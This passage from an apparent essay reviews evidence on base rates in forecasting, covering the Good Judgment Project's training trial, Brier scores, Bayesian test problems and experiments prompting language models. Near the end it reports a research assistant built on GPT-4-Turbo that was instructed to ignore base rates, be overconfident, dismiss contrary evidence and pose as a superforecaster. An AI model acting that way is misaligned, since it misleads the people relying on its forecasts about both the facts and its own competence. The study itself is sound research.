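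Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's other arguments at length and was not trying to end the discussion. He also thought that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded the categories are. Five years earlier, Yudkowsky had held that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that one could at least collect predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and see how many came true.

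Yudkowsky's standard describes well when a base rate should determine the forecast, but it is too strict as a condition for using one at all, since few questions about wars or missile tests would meet it. A forecaster can try several reference classes and compare the base rates. If they all fall between 15 and 25 percent, the choice of class hardly matters. If they range from 17 to 68 percent, as in the North Korean case, the base rate offers little guidance, and the details of the case deserve more weight than usual.

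Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI, urged people in 2019 to use the outside view much more, but by 2021 he wanted them to stop using the phrase. *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists things he had heard people describe that way, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a comparison class. He objects that the shared label gives these other methods the good reputation of base rates without the evidence to justify it. He thinks all of them are sometimes useful and wants people to name the one they mean.

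One reviewer of the post called this too absolute, because people also misuse words like "truth", and said that remembering the outside view had often improved his own judgments. Another reader thought the label marked a real difference between looking for patterns and reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo granted that the milder advice was sensible but stood by his own. Analysts can easily settle the dispute by expecting anyone who cites the outside view to name the class, the number of cases in it and how many turned out each way. Tetlock's 50 percent figure for Arafat would not meet that standard.

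### Subjects that change quickly

AI is also a hard case for base rates because the past may be a poor guide to the pace of change. Kokotajlo points out that the tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitical events less than a year away, so its results do not directly show that comparison classes work for advanced AI. He adds that people say the past is a poor guide to every crisis, and that in geopolitics they have usually been wrong to dismiss it.

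A past average can be a poor base rate when the frequency of events is changing. Suppose some kind of event happens once in the first year and twice as often in each year that follows. After five years there have been 31 events, an average of about six a year, but the next year will bring 32 if the doubling continues. A forecaster who uses the average will then be too low by a factor of five, while one who extends the trend will be right until the doubling stops. Both could say they took the outside view, because both relied on the past.

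If forecasters underestimate AI progress, that alone is not evidence against using base rates. They may have averaged over a period of growth, extended the wrong trend, or known too little about the field. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need the forecasters' written reasons as well as their numbers.

### Do superforecasters reason this way?

Karvetski and colleagues examined written explanations on a large scale, though mainly for geopolitical questions. They trained a computer model on 200 explanations, half of which used a comparison class. The model used words such as "year", "last", "average" and "data" to score each new explanation from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to contain a comparison class.

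They first applied it to 485 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who made 27,507 forecasts in the 2019 tournament. The correlation between a person's average score and their accuracy was 0.18. In the Good Judgment Project's data, which covered 69,263 first forecasts over four years, the correlation was 0.32, the highest for any feature of the writing that they measured. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3 percent of the differences in accuracy between forecasters, and one of 0.32 for about 10 percent.

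Better forecasters mention comparison classes more. This is partly because they write more, but in both sets of data the comparison-class score predicted accuracy better than word count did. Superforecasters stand out less on this measure than the book suggests. After allowing for length, training and teamwork, their scores were only 0.02 higher than other forecasters' scores. The two groups differed more in how far they weighed opposing arguments.

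The model can detect whether someone wrote about the past, but not whether the past determined their forecast. Asking forecasters is no better. In the project's fourth year, they ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. Their answers correlated at only 0.29 with the model's scores and predicted accuracy about half as well as those scores did. Some forecasters evidently believed they were using base rates when their explanations showed little sign of it, or used them without writing them down.

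A more direct test is to give people problems with known answers. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave five such problems to 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters from the same tournaments and 186 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. One was the breast-screening problem that Mandel used to illustrate frequency trees. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell within one percentage point of the Bayesian one.

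| Problem | Correct answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the engine part that failed a test really cracked? | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Did the black ball come from the urn chosen on one roll in six? | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Does the woman with a positive mammogram have cancer? | 8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Which of two equally likely jars did the plain cookie come from? | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
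| Does the person with a positive HIV test have HIV? | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did better on every problem, often by a factor of two or more. But most of them were wrong on the first three, which require combining the base rate with the evidence. The two problems they found easiest don't require that step. In one, the jars are equally likely, so the base rates cancel out. The HIV problem states that 10 infected and 40 uninfected people tested positive, so the answer is 10 out of 50. Gigerenzer's point that counts make such problems easier applies to superforecasters too.

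Superforecasters who missed the exact answer were about as far off as everyone else who missed it. On the cancer problem, their average error was 44 percentage points, compared with 52 for regular forecasters and 47 for undergraduates. A 44-point error is roughly what someone would make by answering 50 percent when the correct answer is 8 percent.

These results are less damaging to the book than they look, because it does not claim that superforecasters calculate with Bayes' theorem. Tetlock and Gardner describe one of them, Tim Minto, as a Bayesian who does not use the theorem, and Principus reproduces their remark that this is true of most superforecasters. Someone who can't solve the mammogram problem can still forecast well by starting from a sensible base rate and adjusting it in the right direction as news comes in. The survey also can't show where the superforecasters' advantage came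 from, because they had worked in teams with other strong forecasters, while the regular forecasters in the comparison had worked alone and received no training in probability.

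## The Good Judgment Project's training and its measured effect

The Good Judgment Project tested its training in a randomised trial. In each of the tournament's four years, it gave some volunteers less than an hour of training and others none, then scored their forecasts over the following months. The trained forecasters scored better every year, but it is much less clear that using base rates was the reason.

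### The tournament and the Brier score

Five university teams competed in the tournament, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity sponsored. Each year, forecasters received 100 to 150 questions of interest to US intelligence agencies, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They chose which questions to answer and could change a forecast as often as they liked. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that all the project's volunteers in the first two years had at least a bachelor's degree, almost two thirds had postgraduate training, and 83 percent were men. The project paid them for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

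The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For each possible outcome, take the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Then square the differences and add them up. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance also gives a 10 percent chance that it will not happen. If it happens, the score is:

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

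If a forecaster gives an event a 90 percent chance and it does not happen, the Brier score is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.5. The project averaged the score over every day a question was open and carried each forecast forward until the forecaster changed it.

### What the training taught

In the first year, the project tested two courses of about 45 minutes each. The probability course used the acronym CHAMP, which the project revised and extended to CHAMPS KNOW in the third year.

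| Letter | CHAMP | CHAMPS KNOW |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | Comparison classes |
| H | Historical trends | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Averaging | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate |
| M | Mathematical models | Mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Predictable biases | Post-mortem analysis |
| S | | Select the right questions to answer |
| K | | Know the power players and their preferences |
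| N | | Norms and protocols of institutions |
| O | | Other perspectives should inform forecasts |
| W | | Wildcards, accidents and black swans |

The lesson on comparison classes taught people to start from base rates. The course also explicitly warned about base-rate neglect, overconfidence, and the tendency to look only for supporting evidence. Short quizzes tested people's understanding.

In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) apply base rates to the US claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. When the United States invaded in 2003, eight of 194 countries (4 percent) had or probably had nuclear weapons. Including chemical and biological weapons, the count was 26 countries (13 percent). In the Middle East, it was three of 18 (17 percent). Chang and colleagues found no record that analysts had considered such a base rate.

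An analyst who started from 17 percent, or odds of 3 to 15, could reach 90 percent only with evidence 45 times as likely if Iraq had the weapons as if it did not. But the comparison class is debatable, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and countries that have done so are probably much more likely than others to have such weapons later.

The other first-year course, scenario training, taught people to imagine more possible futures, question their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases. The project merged the two courses in the second year. In the third year it added the political lessons that KNOW stands for, and in the fourth it changed the S in CHAMPS to stand for advice about how much effort to put into each question.

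### Results by year

Chang and colleagues report the results for people who forecast alone. The gain is the percentage by which the trained group's average Brier score was lower than the untrained group's.

| Year | Untrained people | Their score | Trained people | Their score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | 152 | 0.42 | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |
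| 2 | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

The paper contains two errors that could mislead readers. Its abstract gives the range of gains as 6 to 11 percent, but the text reports a 12 percent gain for year 2, which fits the fall from 0.39 to 0.34. The text on year 4 also attributes the better average to the untrained group, which would mean training made forecasts worse. The labels are evidently swapped, because the paper's summary table shows the trained group ahead and agrees with the reported gain of 7 percent.

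Because forecasters chose their own questions, the researchers also adjusted the scores for each question's difficulty. The trained groups were still more accurate every year, by margins that chance would produce less than 3 percent of the time. They were ahead at both the start and the end of each season, so the benefit lasted for months. Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself improve accuracy.

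The gains are real but modest. The largest, in year 2, is about equal to the gain from lowering a forecast from 44 to 41 percent on an event that does not happen. The two groups' scores also overlapped considerably. If the adjusted scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trained forecaster would have beaten a randomly chosen untrained one about 66 times in 100 in year 2 and 58 times in 100 in year 4. Still, few organisations could improve their forecasts this much with an hour of each person's time.

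### Why the trial does not isolate base rates

Trained forecasters received a whole course, so the trial cannot show how much each lesson contributed. Chang and colleagues, who designed the training to win the tournament, acknowledge this and suggest that later researchers test the principles one at a time.

In the first year, scenario training helped solitary forecasters as much as probability training did, although it was not built around comparison classes. Mellers and colleagues found probability training somewhat better when they also counted people who worked in teams or could see other people's forecasts. Neither result cleanly tests the effect of teaching comparison classes, because scenario training warned people against predicting change too often, which is close to telling them that the base rate of change is low.

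Mellers and colleagues thought training might help most when a question had just opened, because comparison classes are useful before much news has arrived. In year 1, probability training improved the scores of forecasters working alone from 0.44 to 0.40 in a question's first week and from 0.31 to 0.29 in its last. The gain was larger in the first week, when error was also higher. Training reduced error by 9 percent in the first week, 10 percent in the middle two weeks and 6 percent in the last, which only weakly supports the idea.

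The most specific evidence about comparison classes comes from year 4, when trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used. They ticked comparison classes for 580 of their 6,714 explanations, or about 9 percent. Those forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 when trained forecasters explained a forecast without ticking a box and 0.49 when untrained forecasters explained one. Comparison classes were the only principle with a statistically clear link to better accuracy.

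But forecasters decided for themselves when to use a comparison class. They probably did so most often on questions with a long and steady record, which may be easier to forecast. A link between a ticked box and accuracy can therefore be misleading. For example, forecasts with the post-mortem box ticked had an average score of 1.04, probably because people conduct post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong. Chang and colleagues describe these scores as adjusted for difficulty, but adjusted scores should average about zero, and these average far more for both trained and untrained forecasters. They therefore look like raw scores, in which case differences in question difficulty could seriously distort the comparison. Karvetski and colleagues also found that the ticks only loosely matched what forecasters wrote in their explanations.

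Chang and colleagues counted only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, which could have made the groups less comparable. Mellers and colleagues report that each condition started year 1 with an average of 177 people. If the groups that worked alone were about that size, the rule removed roughly a seventh of the untrained group and a third of each trained group. The trained people who remained might have been unusually keen. Their keenness is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Mellers and colleagues also found a clear benefit from training in year 1 when they analysed nearly 1,600 people, almost everyone who started.

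Trained forecasters also updated more often. In year 1 they made 1.58 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 in the untrained group, and in year 3 they made 4.27, compared with 1.90. People who return to a question can use later news, which improves their scores whether or not they know the base rate. Chang and colleagues found that updating accounted for part of the training's effect in years 1 and 3. In their discussion, they say this was true in three of the four years, but their analyses of years 2 and 4 found no such effect. Updating does not fully explain the benefit of training, since training still predicted accuracy in all four years after they controlled for updating. The gain from training was also smallest in year 3, when the difference in updating was largest.

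### Less noise, about the same bias

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used the project's data to ask what kind of error the training reduced. They illustrate bias, information and noise with a game in which players forecast whether a fair coin will land heads on both of two tosses. A player who knows nothing else should say 25 percent. One who sees the first toss should say 50 percent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and this variation reflects information. A player who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one also says 0 or 50 percent, but that variation is noise. A player who thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time says 36 percent, which is bias.

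The researchers analysed forecasts made 30 days before the outcome on 191 yes-or-no questions. They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, so bias meant giving change too high or too low a probability. Among people who forecast alone, less noise lowered the Brier score by 6.2 percent and less bias lowered it by 0.8 percent, while better information contributed nothing. In teams, the reductions were 10.0 percent from less noise, 0.9 percent from less bias and 1.3 percent from better information.

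This is an odd result for training that was meant to reduce biases such as base-rate neglect. The estimates also make it possible to calculate the average forecast and compare it with the base rate. In the statistical model of Satopää and colleagues, the average forecast is:

Φ((m + bias) / √(1 + noise))

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and m is −0.89, which corresponds to a base rate of change of 19 percent. The untrained group had a bias of 0.46 and noise of 0.91, so its average forecast was Φ(−0.43 / √1.91), or 38 percent. The trained group had a bias of 0.45 and noise of 0.70, so its average forecast was 37 percent. Both groups thought change was about twice as likely as it was, so the training did almost nothing to correct this broad kind of base-rate neglect.

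Base rates could still have helped by making forecasts steadier. Suppose the base rate is 20 percent. One forecaster reads an alarming report and answers 70 percent, while another reads a dull one and answers 10. If both start from 20 percent and move only halfway towards those answers, they end at 45 and 15 percent, which halves the gap between them. Satopää and colleagues find this kind of explanation plausible but warn that it is easy to think of after seeing the result. They also suggest that training taught people to use probabilities more precisely, for example by showing them that 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1 while 90 percent means only 9 to 1. That could reduce noise without using base rates.

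Using the base rate alone would have helped most people more than the training did. Satopää and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, so their scores are half as large as the project's. Untrained individuals scored 0.21 and trained individuals 0.19. Someone who gave every change the base rate of 19 percent would have scored 0.19 × 0.81, or about 0.15. Nobody knew the base rate in advance, but any fixed forecast between 5 and 35 percent would also have scored better than the average trained individual.

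This gives some support to the Econlib blogger's case for using only base rates, but it is bad advice for the best forecasters. Trained teams scored 0.14, slightly better than the base rate. Superforecasters scored 0.08 on a smaller set of questions, so they evidently learned a great deal from the details.

### Telling AI systems to use or ignore base rates

Researchers can test base-rate advice more directly on language models, because they can change one instruction and keep everything else the same. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events that could not have been in their training data. The control prompt was a simple request for a probability. The "Base Rate First" prompt added the base-rate advice from *Superforecasting*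 in two sentences.

This advice improved the Brier score by 0.011 (roughly 5 percent) on the scale from 0 to 1. The researchers could not rule out chance as the explanation in their main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models. In a simpler analysis without that allowance, the improvement was 0.016 and statistically significant. Asking how many of 100 similar cases would turn out "yes" improved the score slightly more, by 0.014 in the main analysis. Asking for several comparison classes improved it by only 0.004.

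Even these small gains may not come from base rates. A prompt to reason step by step, with no mention of base rates, also improved the score by 0.011. The control prompt included no instruction to reason, so the models may have benefited from reasoning before they answered. In a second study, which added two models designed to reason at length, the researchers combined the base-rate and step-by-step prompts, and the gain disappeared.

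A prompt asking for Bayesian reasoning made forecasts clearly worse, by 0.030, although it also told the models to start from a prior based on historical data. It then asked them to update the probability after each new piece of information. The resulting forecasts were on average 20 points away from 50 percent, compared with 13 for the control prompt. The models may have treated overlapping details as separate evidence and so adjusted their forecasts too much.

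In an earlier experiment, *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether people forecast worse with an assistant that neglects base rates. They asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group used an assistant built on GPT-4-Turbo, then among the strongest models, and instructed to start from comparison classes and base rates. Another group used the same model, instructed to ignore both and be overconfident. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

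The researchers measured each person's error on a common scale for all six questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers prompted the assistants for their own forecasts, the biased one was further off on every question. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471 percent, compared with 20 percent for the superforecasting assistant.

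One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on the result. Some people seem to have confused computing power with Bitcoin's price, so their answers were far too low. The biased assistant's users gave much higher, more accurate answers. Without that question, the average errors were 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.47 with the biased one, and the difference between the assistants became statistically significant. The researchers decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data, so this result is weaker evidence than the original comparison.

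Even the gap of 0.07 cannot be attributed to base rates alone, because the biased assistant was also instructed to take extreme positions, dismiss contrary evidence and present itself as a superforecaster. A cleaner test would give both groups the same assistant and change only its instructions about base rates.
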